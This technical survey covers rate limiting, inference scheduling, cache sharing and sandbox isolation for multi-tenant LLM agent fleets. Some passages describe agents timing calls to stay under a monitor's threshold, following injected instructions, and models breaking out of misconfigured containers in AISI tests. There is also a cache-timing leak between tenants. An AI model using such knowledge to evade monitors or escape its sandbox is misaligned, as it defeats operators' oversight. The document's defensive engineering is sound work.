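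Actual traffic grows much less than these upper bounds suggest. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services with three retries each and measured at most 1.34 times the normal traffic, because full queues dropped the excess. The retries still did harm because they competed with new requests for places in the queue. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, 41.5% of all requests succeeded with retries and 55.4% without. Mehan and Saluja's remedy, a shared retry budget that shrinks as failures rise, raised the success rate to 54.9%, about the same as without retries.

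Retries worked well in the HiveMind tests because many of the simulated errors were random and brief, and a single failed call could make a whole agent fail. An operator can keep that benefit by letting only one layer retry and capping retries as a share of traffic.

During a longer failure, it is better to stop sending requests for a while, and a circuit breaker is software that does this. While the breaker is closed, it lets requests pass and counts failures. HiveMind's breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, and then refuses all requests for ten seconds. It then becomes half-open and lets one request through as a test, closing if the request succeeds and opening again if it fails. HiveMind also halves its concurrency limit at every error, which prevents a burst when the breaker closes.

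Whether a retry is safe depends on the error. A service that returns a 429 error has not carried out the request, so repeating it only adds load. After a timeout, the client doesn't know whether the action went through, and a retry might send the same payment twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that, in tests, agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and that checking the state of the outside service first made this less common. *ChromaFlow* (2026) points out that when the cause is something like a missing file, a retry uses up time and budget and fails again.

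Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the correct key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when an extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. Having the software around the model attach the key is safer.

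### Adjusting to behaviour

Load-based limits treat a healthy agent and a runaway one alike. A behaviour-based limit slows one agent when its actions look wrong, even if there is plenty of capacity. Every signal it might use also has harmless explanations:

| Signal | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | The agent is stuck in a loop | It is checking on a long job |
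| Many errors | It is guessing at addresses or permissions | A service is down |
| New destinations | It is following injected instructions | The task involves research |
| Rising cost per step | A faulty tool returns more and more text | The project is large |

*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, by default raises an agent's risk score after 20 calls to one tool or 60 calls in total within a minute, and raises it further after ten calls to one tool within five seconds. The median Harvard agent stays far below these thresholds, but an agent that opens ten files in quick succession can reach the five-second one. Frequency is therefore only one part of the score, and operators can change the thresholds. Ansari records that OpenAI also limits how fast some traffic may increase, and can move requests to its standard service with no notice except a field in the response.

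A lowered limit also needs a way to recover. If it recovers after a fixed time, a looping agent gets its full speed back while still looping. If only a person can restore it, a false alarm at night may delay work for hours. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, bases trust on conduct. Each agent's trust score is the share of its actions that were good, with bad actions given much more weight.

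Suppose an agent has nine good points and one bad point, for a trust score of 0.9, and a violation adds ten bad points. The score falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and the agent needs 90 good actions to bring it back to 0.9. An operator could multiply the agent's normal rate by this score. At the median Harvard pace, recovery from one false alarm would then take about 25 minutes.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a rate limit that falls when an agent misbehaves and later rises again. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing caps on text, steps and spending against compromised tools that run up an agent's bill. A fixed cap of five tool-calling steps in a row stopped all 60 runs of legitimate workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. A cap tied to how fast the agent's text was growing stopped none of them, and with that change the full set of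 caps still caught all 41 recorded attacks. But the researchers designed the new cap on those same workflows, so it might do worse on others.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues ran 24 workflows with a fixed budget of $0.10 and again with a budget that could rise to $0.13 and $0.16 as the surrounding software confirmed progress. The model completed 13 workflows with the fixed budget, at an average cost of $0.099, and 22 with the rising one, at an average cost of $0.113. It isn't clear how much the progress checks contributed, because a fixed budget of $0.16 might have done just as well. However, that budget would also give the extra money to an agent that was making no progress.

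A detector for abnormal text growth raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. At that rate, a fleet of 200 agents with ten sessions each per day would have about four false alarms a day. If one session in 10,000 went wrong, there would be a real case every five days, and about 95% of alarms would be false even if the detector caught every real case. Stopping an agent at every alarm would therefore destroy a lot of good work. Halving the agent's rate would do much less damage and give someone time to investigate.

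### How agents respond to refusals

Agents may succeed despite frequent refusals. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *AIRTBench*, gave 12 models 70 security challenges through a service that limited their requests. Most models attempted each challenge ten times. Results for six of them were:

| Model | Runs that hit the limit | Average refusals per run | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 19.8 | 34.3% |
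| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 17.7 | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 33.3% | 6.6 | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9% | 5.1 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4% | 4.3 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.9% | 1.7 | 16.9% |

Dawson and colleagues suggest that the two Gemini 2.5 models adapted well to the limit. But every model ran only with the limit in place, so the results don't show how many challenges it failed because of refusals. A model that sends more requests may both hit the limit more often and find more solutions. In the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the limit, it received about 52 refusals on average, which looks more like persistence than adaptation. All of these models are also more than a year old.

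### Starving other agents

Under an adaptive limit, one agent's load can reduce what the others get. If the five tenants of the illustrative fleet share one controller, a tenant that floods the endpoint increases the delay, and the controller halves the limit for all five. The flooding tenant probably also gets most of the remaining places, because it has the most calls waiting. A shared circuit breaker is worse, because one tenant's errors can shut out the other four completely. HiveMind's breaker refuses all agents alike, which is reasonable when they belong to one user but not when they belong to several tenants.

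Separate limits for each tenant prevent most of this. AWS recommends testing them regularly by having one tenant overload the service and measuring the delay for the others. The operator can also guarantee every tenant a minimum that the controller may not reduce. If five tenants are each guaranteed two calls and the total limit falls from 20 calls to 10, each tenant keeps two and the flooding tenant loses its calls above that minimum.

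Behaviour-based limits have a similar weakness. Someone can get another tenant's agent slowed down by making it misbehave, for example through text it reads. The operator can reduce this risk by relying on its own logs instead of reports from other agents. The operator should also leave a slowed agent enough capacity to save its work.

### Agents that adapt to the rule

An agent may time its calls to stay just below a threshold. It need not be malicious, since a model trained on rate-limited tasks could learn whatever pace gets the most done. With *ClawSentry*'s default of 60 calls a minute, an agent could make about 3,500 calls an hour without reaching the threshold for total calls. The threshold then acts as a fixed limit, so operators should set it no higher than a rate they could tolerate all day.

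A hard cap behind the adaptive rule also limits the total cost. Zhang and colleagues built attack records that kept text growth below their detector's threshold, and the other caps stopped every one. The most expensive reached about $0.105, compared with $3.40 for the most expensive attack they had measured without the caps. But the records were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by reacting to the caps.

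Operators can make adaptation harder by measuring activity over hours as well as seconds and by adding it up across all agents working on the same task. They can also keep the detection thresholds private. Ordinary rate limits and waiting times should stay public, because a healthy agent can plan around a known wait but may keep retrying if it gets no explanation.

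## Dividing model inference among agents

Rate limits, such as a provider's published cap on requests per minute, control which model calls reach the servers. The admitted calls then compete for the same processors and memory, so the server still needs a rule for whose call runs next and whose stored text stays in memory.

### Batches and the KV cache

A model server handles each request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it reads the input, processing many tokens in parallel. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the server stores intermediate results called keys and values in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. If the server keeps the cache after a request ends, the agent's next call needs prefill only for the text added since.

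The server has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory at every decode step. Doing that for a single request leaves most of the server's computing capacity unused, so the server generates tokens for many requests in a batch. With continuous batching, it removes finished requests between steps and fills their places from the queue. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Token-as-a-Utility* that on one graphics processor (GPU), the cost of an output token from the model Llama-3.1-8B falls by a factor of 22.5 as the batch grows from one request to 70.

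An agent with a long context slows the others in its batch. Its prefill competes with their decoding, although servers can reduce this by splitting long inputs into chunks. Its cache also takes up memory that could hold other requests. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a small server with cache space for 10,000 tokens. That is enough for 19 requests of 512 tokens each, but a single 5,000-token request leaves room for only nine of them.

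One agent's long context also slows every decode step for the whole batch, because the server reads each request's cache at every step. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 GB of weights at one byte each, and its cache uses about 0.13 MB per token. With 32 requests of 2,048 tokens, the server reads 8 GB of weights and 8.6 GB of cache per step. Adding a single agent with 65,536 tokens adds another 8.6 GB, which makes each step about 50% longer for everyone.

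### Fair queueing by tokens

vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, runs requests in order of arrival by default. If one agent sends 100 calls at once, its neighbours' next calls wait behind all of them. A rate limit prevents this but leaves capacity unused when the neighbours are quiet. In 2024 Sheng and colleagues proposed the Virtual Token Counter, which gives each client a counter for the work the server has done for it:

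1. When a request joins the batch, the server adds its number of input tokens, times a weight w_p, to the client's counter.
2. After each decode step, the server adds a weight w_q for every token it has generated for that client.
3. When the batch has room, the server finds the waiting client with the lowest counter and admits that client's oldest request. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit in memory.

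In the tests, w_p was 1 and w_q was 2, because output tokens take more resources to produce. Suppose agent A sends requests with 2,000 input and 200 output tokens, and agent B sends requests with 200 of each. Each request from A counts as 2,400 units and each from B as 600, so when both always have requests waiting, the server completes about four of B's for each of A's. This doesn't require the length of an answer in advance, because the server counts output tokens as it generates them.

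An idle agent would return with a low counter and could monopolise the server until it caught up. The server therefore raises a returning agent's counter to the lowest counter among the agents already waiting, unless it is already higher. If no agents are waiting, the server uses the counter of the agent that left the queue last. Agents earn no credit for unused capacity, unlike in a token bucket.

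Sheng and colleagues proved a bound on how unequal the service can become. Let L be the largest number of input tokens in a request, and M the number of tokens that fit in the batch. Over any period in which two clients both have requests waiting, the work done for them differs by at most

2 × max(w_p L, w_q M).

The server always picks the client with the lowest counter, so the counters of two waiting clients never differ by more than the maximum in this formula. A client's counter rises by the amount of work done for it, so the difference in work done for two clients over a period can't exceed the gap between their counters at the start plus the gap at the end. A scheduler that keeps its memory full and never interrupts a request can't guarantee a difference below w_q M, so the bound is at most twice the best possible.

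The bound doesn't grow with time, which makes it useful for containing a runaway agent, but it does grow with memory. For the small server it is 40,000 units, or 20,000 output tokens, which is about 26 seconds of work at the 779 tokens a second the server reached in one test. On a larger server with room for a million tokens, the bound is two million output tokens, so short-term shares could be very uneven.

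That test replayed ten minutes of traffic for 27 clients, based on records from the public chatbot site Chatbot Arena. A limit of five requests a minute per client gave more even service than the Virtual Token Counter but reduced throughput to 340 tokens a second. Raising the limit to 30 increased throughput to 747 tokens a second but made service less even than with the counter. In another test, one client sent 30 requests a minute while a second steadily increased its rate until the server was overloaded. The first client's response time hardly changed.

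The original weights suit agents badly. They assign 70,402 units to the median request on the platform that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues studied, almost all of them for cached input. Counting only the new input, at roughly 1,700 units, would understate the load, because the server still has to hold the cached text in memory and read it at every decode step. Aun and colleagues measured the cost of a cached input token at 58% of that of a fresh one when the answer was 420 tokens long. The method also works with other cost formulas, so an operator could give cached tokens their own weight.

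However, a fixed price per request cannot exactly match the GPU time each request uses, because the server reads the model's weights once per step regardless of how many requests share the batch. Ten identical requests therefore use less GPU time together than one after another. In a simulation by Aun and colleagues with five tenants and four models, charging the same price for every token made one tenant pay 7.36 times as much per unit of GPU time as another. Adjusting the bill afterwards for the recorded batch size reduced this ratio to 1.06.

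### Equal shares for agents or for tenants

A fair scheduler divides capacity equally between clients, but the operator has to decide what counts as a client. Suppose one tenant runs a single agent, another runs nine, and all ten always have calls waiting:

| Client | Share of the first tenant | Share of the second tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 10% | 90% |
| Each tenant | 50% | 50% |

If a server divides its capacity equally among agents, a tenant can get more by starting more agents. For example, one tenant may run a single agent while another runs nine. If each of the nine starts nine sub-agents that also count as clients, 91 agents compete and the first tenant's share falls from 10% to 1.1%. A faulty agent that keeps starting sub-agents would have the same effect unintentionally. Dividing capacity equally among tenants prevents this, but each of the nine agents then gets only 5.6%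 of the server while the single agent gets 50%.

The choice also affects how long a quiet client may have to wait. When a client has no requests waiting or running, the Virtual Token Counter guarantees that its next request will start within a time proportional to n − 1, where n is the number of clients. In the illustrative fleet, n is 5 if the server counts tenants as clients and 200 if it counts agents, so counting agents makes the guaranteed maximum wait about 50 times as long.

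It makes sense to divide capacity between tenants first and then among each tenant's agents, as with nested rate limits. If a tenant pays for more capacity, the operator can give it a larger weight. The server divides each addition to that tenant's counter by the weight, so a tenant with a weight of 3 gets three times the service of one with a weight of 1. Other tenants get a tenant's unused share only while it is idle, so it loses nothing.

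### Scheduling whole tasks

An agent's task may take dozens of model calls, with tool calls between them, and the user waits for the whole task to finish. A scheduler that treats each call separately may delay a short task that is nearly done by running a long task's next call first. *Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 as *Agentix*, describes a system that adds up the processing time each task has received and runs calls from the task with the lowest total first. In the paper's example, two long and two short tasks share a server that can run two calls at once. The total waiting time is 18 units when calls run in order of arrival and 12 with Agentix.

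This rule also helps with containment, because an agent's calls rank lower the longer it loops. But it undercounts the total work of a task with many sub-agents. For tasks with parallel branches, Agentix uses the time of the longest branch instead of the sum, so 20 parallel sub-agents that have each used ten minutes count as ten minutes, not 200. Luo and colleagues do this to speed up the branch that the rest of the task is waiting for. Limiting a task's total work would require a separate counter.

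Agentix assumes that a task that has run for a long time probably has a lot left to do. *Continuum* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in 100 recorded coding tasks and 100 web-search tasks, where the expected remaining work generally shrank as a task went on. In the paper's tests, Agentix's rule did worse on the coding tasks than simpler methods. The Continuum system mostly gives priority to the task that arrived first.

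Continuum also deals with the cache during tool calls. When an agent calls a tool, the server can either keep the agent's cache, which occupies memory while unused, or discard it and process the text again later. Many servers discard it when other requests are waiting. Copying the cache to cheaper memory avoids the repeated processing, but the returning agent still has to wait for space on the GPU, and these waits add up over many tool calls.

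Continuum keeps the cache for a limited time τ, which it chooses to maximise

p(τ) × (R + ηQ) − τ.

Here p(τ) is the share of past calls to the same tool that finished within τ, R is the time to rebuild or reload the cache, and Q is the average wait for space after a cache is discarded. The factor η, normally between 0 and 1, measures how predictably tasks approach their end as they make more calls. The amount of memory doesn't appear because a larger cache increases the drawback and the benefit in the same proportion.

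Suppose 80% of a tool's calls finish within one second, 90% within five and all within 60. If keeping the cache saves ten seconds, the expected saving minus the time limit is 7 seconds for a one-second limit, 4 for a five-second limit and −50 for a 60-second limit, so Continuum keeps the cache for up to one second. If keeping the cache saves 50 seconds, a five-second limit is slightly better than a one-second limit. A limit is necessary because a few tool calls take far longer than the rest. In the coding records, the slowest 10% of calls to the change-directory command took 94.1% of its total time.

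Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderAgent*, found that repeated processing made requests take up to 7.14 times as long when too many agents competed for cache memory. ThunderAgent checks memory at regular intervals and pauses whole tasks when their caches no longer fit. It first pauses tasks that are waiting for tools, starting with those that have the shortest texts. It also gives an idle cache less weight the longer the tool call runs, so a long test suite doesn't hold memory indefinitely.

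ThunderAgent tends to pause agents with short texts because their caches take less work to rebuild. Kang and colleagues measure this work as memory multiplied by time, and model it as proportional to the square of the cache's length. Discarding ten caches of 10,000 tokens frees as much memory as discarding one of 100,000, but rebuilding them takes a tenth of the work. This is efficient, but it favours a runaway agent whose text keeps growing. If that agent also calls the model constantly, it is among the last that ThunderAgent pauses, although short tasks do resume first.

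The three systems compare as follows:

| System | Calls that run first | Cache during a tool call | Reported gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentix | Those of the task with the least processing time so far | No special protection | 4–15 times vLLM's at the same delay |
| Continuum | Those whose cache it has kept, then those of the earliest task | Kept for a calculated time | 1.10–3.22 times |
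| ThunderAgent | Those of active tasks; paused tasks with short texts resume first | Kept until memory runs short, with less weight over time | 1.48–3.58 times vLLM's |

Kang and colleagues report that ThunderAgent has 1.17–3.31 times Continuum's throughput. Li and colleagues report 144.9 steps a minute for Continuum and 114.8 for ThunderAgent. Each team found its own system faster, but they used different models, machines and tasks, so the results don't show which is better. Both found that keeping caches across tool calls gives higher throughput than vLLM's default, which completed 93.4 steps a minute in Li and colleagues' tests.

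Better scheduling can also increase how many tasks succeed. Li and colleagues ran 500 real coding tasks on an unnamed company's servers, and agents solved more of them with Continuum than with the other systems. Under those other systems, some tasks exceeded a 15-minute limit and counted as failures. Delays fell by a factor of up to 8.18 on the company's servers, compared with 1.12–3.66 in the main tests.

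None of the three ranking rules depends on which tenant a task belongs to. A tenant that starts many short tasks could do well under Agentix, and one that submits a large batch early could do well under Continuum. An operator with several tenants would still have to divide the server's time and memory among them and apply these rules within each tenant's share. Tool calls compete for host machines in a similar way, and *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) holds back demanding calls until the host has enough free capacity.

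### Throughput floors and contention ratios

When tenants share a server equally, each gets less throughput as more become active. A tenant that needs a minimum can buy a throughput floor, a number of tokens per second that the server provides regardless of what other tenants do. Aun and colleagues describe how to provide one in software on a shared GPU. The scheduler reserves part of each step's token budget for the tenant, sets aside cache memory so that other tenants' long texts can't block its requests, and keeps its model loaded.

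A floor doesn't guarantee how quickly each token arrives. That depends on how much the operator has sold, which Aun and colleagues express as a contention ratio:

contention ratio = sum of the throughput floors sold ÷ total throughput of the servers in the same run.

If three tenants each have a floor of 90 tokens a second and the servers produce 1,000 in total, the ratio is 0.27. Aun and colleagues tested how often requests with a latency guarantee met their target for the time per output token when all tenants used their full floors. The target in the hardware tests was 50 milliseconds. They calculated the result with a model calibrated on three GPUs, and also measured it on the GPUs themselves:

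| Contention ratio | Source | Share meeting the latency target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Calibrated model | 1.00 |
| 0.27 | Calibrated model | 0.71 |
| 0.47 | Calibrated model | 0.04 |
| up to 0.31 | Measured | 1.00 |
| 0.43 | Measured | 0.82 |
| 0.56 | Measured | 0.12 |

The real servers did better than predicted, probably because the model doesn't account for splitting long inputs into chunks. Both sets of results drop sharply at a ratio below 0.6, when the floors sold are still well under the servers' total output. A larger batch produces more tokens in total but makes every step longer, and all requests in the batch must wait for the step to finish. Giving a request priority can get it into the batch sooner but doesn't shorten the steps.

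If the five tenants of the illustrative fleet shared servers that produce 1,000 tokens a second, a ratio of 0.31 would allow each tenant a floor of 62 tokens a second. Its 40 agents would share that floor, which is enough for one median response of 188 tokens about every three seconds. The threshold depends on the hardware, model and latency target, so an operator has to measure it.

An operator could sell much more if tenants rarely used their floors. In the calibrated model, unused floors did no harm even at a ratio of 5.5. But tenants may all become active at once, for example when a failed service recovers and hundreds of waiting agents resume. An operator that has oversold its servers can then protect a few tenants but can't meet the latency target for all of them.

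### Sharing cached text between tenants

Two requests can use the same cached text if they begin with the same tokens. Requests from agents that run the same program often do, because each starts with the same system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and tool descriptions. A server that shares this text across tenants processes it once and stores one copy.

Sharing a cache can also reveal what other tenants have sent. The server returns the first token sooner if the beginning of the request is already in its cache, so a tenant can learn from the response time whether somebody else recently sent the same beginning. This leak is harmless for a public system prompt but not for a confidential document. A rate limit reduces the number of guesses a tenant can test, but one correct guess is enough to confirm that another tenant is working on a particular text.

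To prevent this, the server can add the tenant's identity to the label under which it stores each piece of text, so that a request matches only text from the same tenant. The tenants can still share one pool of memory. The server has to process any text they have in common separately for each tenant, but this extra work is probably small for most agents. Luo and colleagues measured how often the server found a request's text in its cache. Within one task, the rate was over 90% at every input length. Between tasks, it fell exponentially with input length, which suggests that the tasks had little text in common except the system prompt.

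Those measurements cover chatbots and a program that searches through many possible solutions, and Luo and colleagues didn't run a server with separate caches. The cost for the illustrative fleet can be estimated. Suppose each of the 200 agents has a text of 70,026 tokens, of which the first 10,000 are identical for all agents, and one pool of memory holds everything:

| Who shares cached text | Copies of the common text | Total tokens stored | Extra memory |
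|---|---|---|---|
| All tenants | 1 | 12.02 million | – |
| Agents of the same tenant | 5 | 12.06 million | 0.3% |
| Nobody | 200 | 14.01 million | 17% |

Separating the tenants adds almost no overhead here. If the fleet ran on ten servers, and each handled agents from all five tenants, the extra memory would rise to about 3%, because every server would need five copies instead of one. Tenants whose agents all read the same large public codebase would lose more. Separating every agent adds much more overhead and makes sense only if a tenant's agents mustn't learn about each other's work.

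Giving each tenant a fixed part of the memory would separate tenants more strictly but could be very inefficient. A busy tenant could run out of space and have to process the same texts repeatedly while memory reserved for an idle tenant stayed empty. The slowdown of up to 7.14 times that Kang and colleagues measured shows how much a shortage can hurt performance. A shared pool with a guaranteed minimum for each tenant wastes less memory. But a tenant could still notice its own text disappearing from the cache and infer that others are busy, though not what they are sending.

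The operator can recover most of the lost savings by sharing only text it has approved, such as the system prompt of a public coding agent. A tenant who gets a fast response then learns at most that somebody else uses the same agent. The operator can also share everything but delay each response that matches another tenant's cached text, so that the response takes as long as it would without the cache. The server still saves the computation, but tenants lose the faster response, and the delay has to match the real processing time closely to hide the difference.

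## Separating agents' execution environments

A fair scheduler keeps agents from crowding out each other's model calls. Their tool calls run on host machines, where a command from one agent can reach another's files unless the operating system prevents it. This is the job of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and the network. A program can't open a file or a connection by itself. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks whether the program has permission. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the call and how much neighbours share:

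| Boundary | What neighbours share | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Processes under one user | Files, keys and kernel | Nothing |
| Containers | The host's kernel | The kernel or the container's configuration |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind an extra layer | The extra layer, then the host's kernel |
| MicroVMs | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor or a virtual device |
| WebAssembly | The runtime, often within one process | The runtime or a function it supplies |
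| Confidential virtual machines | The hardware and a hypervisor that can't read their memory | The hypervisor and the processor's memory protection |

### Processes and containers

Two agents that run as ordinary processes under one user account have the same permissions. When either opens a file, the kernel checks only whether the user may read it, so each agent can read the other's project and the user's login keys. Either can also connect to any address the user can reach. According to *SideKernel* (2026), anecdotal evidence suggests that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox.

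Linux can restrict a single process further. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a program that gives the kernel a list of the directories and network ports each command may use. When the command opens a file, the kernel compares the path with the list. If a rule names a particular host, the kernel passes the connection request to a supervisor process, which checks the address and makes the connection for the command.

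On a Ryzen 5 5500U processor, this added about 5 ms to a command's startup time. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds with the supervisor and 20 without it, a negligible difference next to a model call that takes seconds. But a bug in the kernel could defeat all these rules.

A container, such as one started with Docker, gives a group of processes its own view of the system. Namespaces determine which files, processes and network connections the group can see, filters block some system calls, and control groups cap processor and memory use. All containers on a host share its kernel, which applies each container's own file tree and network settings when an agent's code opens a file or connection. So, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Configuration mistakes can also break the boundary. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*,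 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that current models have broken out of misconfigured containers in the institute's tests.

Containers start in a fraction of a second and add little work to most system calls, but they can still slow programs down. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the database program Redis reached about 76% of its normal throughput in Docker, while Sandlock had no measurable effect. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that starting the container and the agent program took 31–48% of total task time, but this figure doesn't show how much the container alone contributed.

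### gVisor

gVisor, developed by Google, adds a second kernel layer that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts, which each container gets separately. The Sentry receives system calls and does most of the work of a kernel. To open a file, it sends a request to the Gofer, which handles the host's files. For a connection, the agent's code uses gVisor's own network software instead of the host's. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still needs a flaw in the host's kernel, and the Sentry can make only a limited set of calls to it.

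Containers still share some resources even when gVisor works as designed. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* warns that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host. Two containers that read the same file may therefore use one copy in the host's memory, which could reveal something about one container's activity to the other.

In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added about 2–5 ms to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. Model calls took 500–3,000 ms, so the connection delay hardly mattered. The paper also considers the slower file reads unimportant, because model calls don't wait for them. That reasoning is less convincing for coding agents, which use many of their tool calls to read files. Some build tools also depend on details of Linux that gVisor handles differently.

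### MicroVMs

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and a hypervisor divides the physical hardware between the machines. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with few virtual devices. When an agent's code opens a file, the guest kernel handles the call inside the machine. It requests blocks from a virtual disk, which the host supplies, only if the data isn't already in memory. When the code opens a network connection, the guest kernel prepares the packets and passes them to a virtual network card. An agent that takes full control of its guest kernel still has to compromise the hypervisor or one of these virtual devices to reach another virtual machine on the same host.

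*Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker, Amazon's microVM system, because it has few devices and starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes microVMs as the usual choice on agent platforms, including Amazon's AgentCore, and containers as too weak to separate many tenants.

Moore and Zenla (2025) point out in *Goldilocks Isolation* that Firecracker still depends on the host's kernel, because it uses KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux. They also note that researchers have found weaknesses in how such systems forward operations to the host. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, whose product uses Xen, a smaller hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware.

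A separate kernel doesn't necessarily make system calls slower. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed a very simple call on a server with an EPYC 9654 processor, and it took 96 nanoseconds in a virtual machine and 404 in an ordinary container. The container needed extra protections against data leaks at every call to the host's kernel, which added about 300 nanoseconds. The virtual machine needed them only when it switched to the host.

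Memory adds more overhead. When a program uses new memory, both the guest kernel and the hypervisor may have to provide it. If the host is itself a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider's hypervisor also has to intervene. Earlier work cited in the ParaCell paper found that this more than doubled start-up time. A host can reduce these interventions by allocating memory in 2 MB blocks instead of 4 KB ones, but agents often leave the larger blocks partly unused. In recorded coding tasks, using the larger blocks increased memory use by 23.3% on average.

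If each agent in the illustrative fleet needs 2.56 GB of memory with small blocks, it needs about 3.16 GB with large ones. A 128 GB host then has room for 40 agents instead of 50, so the fleet needs five hosts instead of four. However, small blocks can slow agents considerably inside rented machines. In tests on such machines, ParaCell's design finished agent tasks an estimated 24.8% faster than virtual machines with small blocks, but only 1% faster than those with large ones.

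A microVM may also keep memory that a tool no longer needs. Tide lets the agent program notify the host when a tool has finished or the agent is waiting for the model, so the host can reclaim memory. On a server with a Xeon Gold 5317 processor, this cut memory use over time by 34–45% for three agent programs, which ran 1.1–5.1% longer. The memory figures exclude memory already in use at the start, so the saving for a whole machine would be smaller. The saving is also fairly uncertain because each task was run only once.

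### WebAssembly runtimes

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, which a runtime executes inside an ordinary process. It isn't clearly a shared-kernel or a separate-kernel approach, and *SideKernel* groups it with systems in which the language's own software enforces the boundary. A program can reach only the memory that the runtime gives it, and it can't make system calls directly. To open a file, it calls a function supplied by the runtime, which checks that the operator has granted access to the file's directory before making the system call itself. Network connections work the same way, if the runtime supports them.

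A bug in the runtime, or a supplied function that allows too much, can give the program all the permissions of the host process. An operator can limit the damage by putting the runtime inside a container or microVM.

WebAssembly programs can start quickly and use little memory because they don't need their own kernel, but measurements for agents are hard to find. The main difficulty for coding agents is compatibility, since most compilers, browsers and command-line tools come as ordinary machine code and would have to be recompiled or replaced. WebAssembly is therefore better suited to small, fixed-purpose tools, such as a file converter, than to a general command line.

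### Confidential virtual machines

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the machine's memory and prevents the host from reading or changing it. The guest kernel handles files and connections as in a microVM. But the disk and network belong to a host that the tenant doesn't trust, so the machine has to encrypt private data and copy it to unprotected memory before sending it to either.

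A confidential virtual machine protects an agent from the host and from a neighbour that has taken over the hypervisor, but it protects the host from the agent no better than an ordinary virtual machine does. The operator also can't inspect a misbehaving agent's memory from outside, and has to monitor it from inside the machine or through its network traffic. Confidential machines therefore make most sense for tenants who don't trust the operator.

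In tests reported in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, compared with 6.5 for a conventional one, and made 28% fewer random disk reads per second. The test server had two EPYC 9654 processors and 1.5 TB of memory. AMD's processors also limit a server to about 500 confidential machines. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), which designs confidential containers for Arm processors, found that existing confidential containers took 27–32% longer than ordinary ones in a test where many processes exchange messages.

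### Several agents in one confidential machine

Bodea and colleagues designed Omega to spread these costs over many agents. It places the agents in one confidential machine and uses AMD's privilege levels, which prevent software from reaching memory at a more privileged level. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level and checks the other software at start-up. The platform that starts agents and handles their data runs at the next level, and the agents run below it.

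Agents have no direct access to the disk or network. When an agent calls an outside tool, the platform checks the request against rules set by the developer and user, and forwards it if the rules allow it. This check took about 40 ms, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model call. The platform checks messages between agents in a similar way, then passes them through shared memory.

Omega used 5.66 times less memory than separate virtual machines, 10.55 times less than separate confidential virtual machines, and only 1.54 GiB more than containers. But each agent in the experiment ran an idle loop, so almost all the memory was overhead. With agents running large test suites, Omega would save a smaller share of the total memory.

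Communication along a chain of agents was up to 7.4 times faster than between separate confidential machines, which exchanged messages as web requests. The paper's introduction gives a more than tenfold improvement, which is higher than the measured results. The effect on whole tasks was modest. Each round of an agent's loop took 5–20% less time than with separate confidential machines, partly because agents started faster, but 36% longer on average than with containers, which used a graphics processor without confidential protection.

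Agents in separate confidential machines have separate kernels and separately protected memory. Omega puts its agents in one machine, and its privilege levels can't separate them because they all run at the same level. Instead, it separates them in software by giving each agent its own address space and controlling which memory that space contains. The prototype's platform runs on Linux, so the agents depend on a shared kernel. A flaw in that kernel could expose all of them, and a machine crash would stop them all.

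The prototype also ran without the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time per task, which is plausible. However, they haven't tested whether the complete system isolates its agents. Omega's rules blocked every attack in five scenarios, in one case by asking the user for confirmation, but those attacks used harmful tool calls, and no agent tried to read another agent's memory. The design also doesn't address side channels, through which one agent might infer another's data from effects such as timing.

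### Whether a shared kernel is good enough

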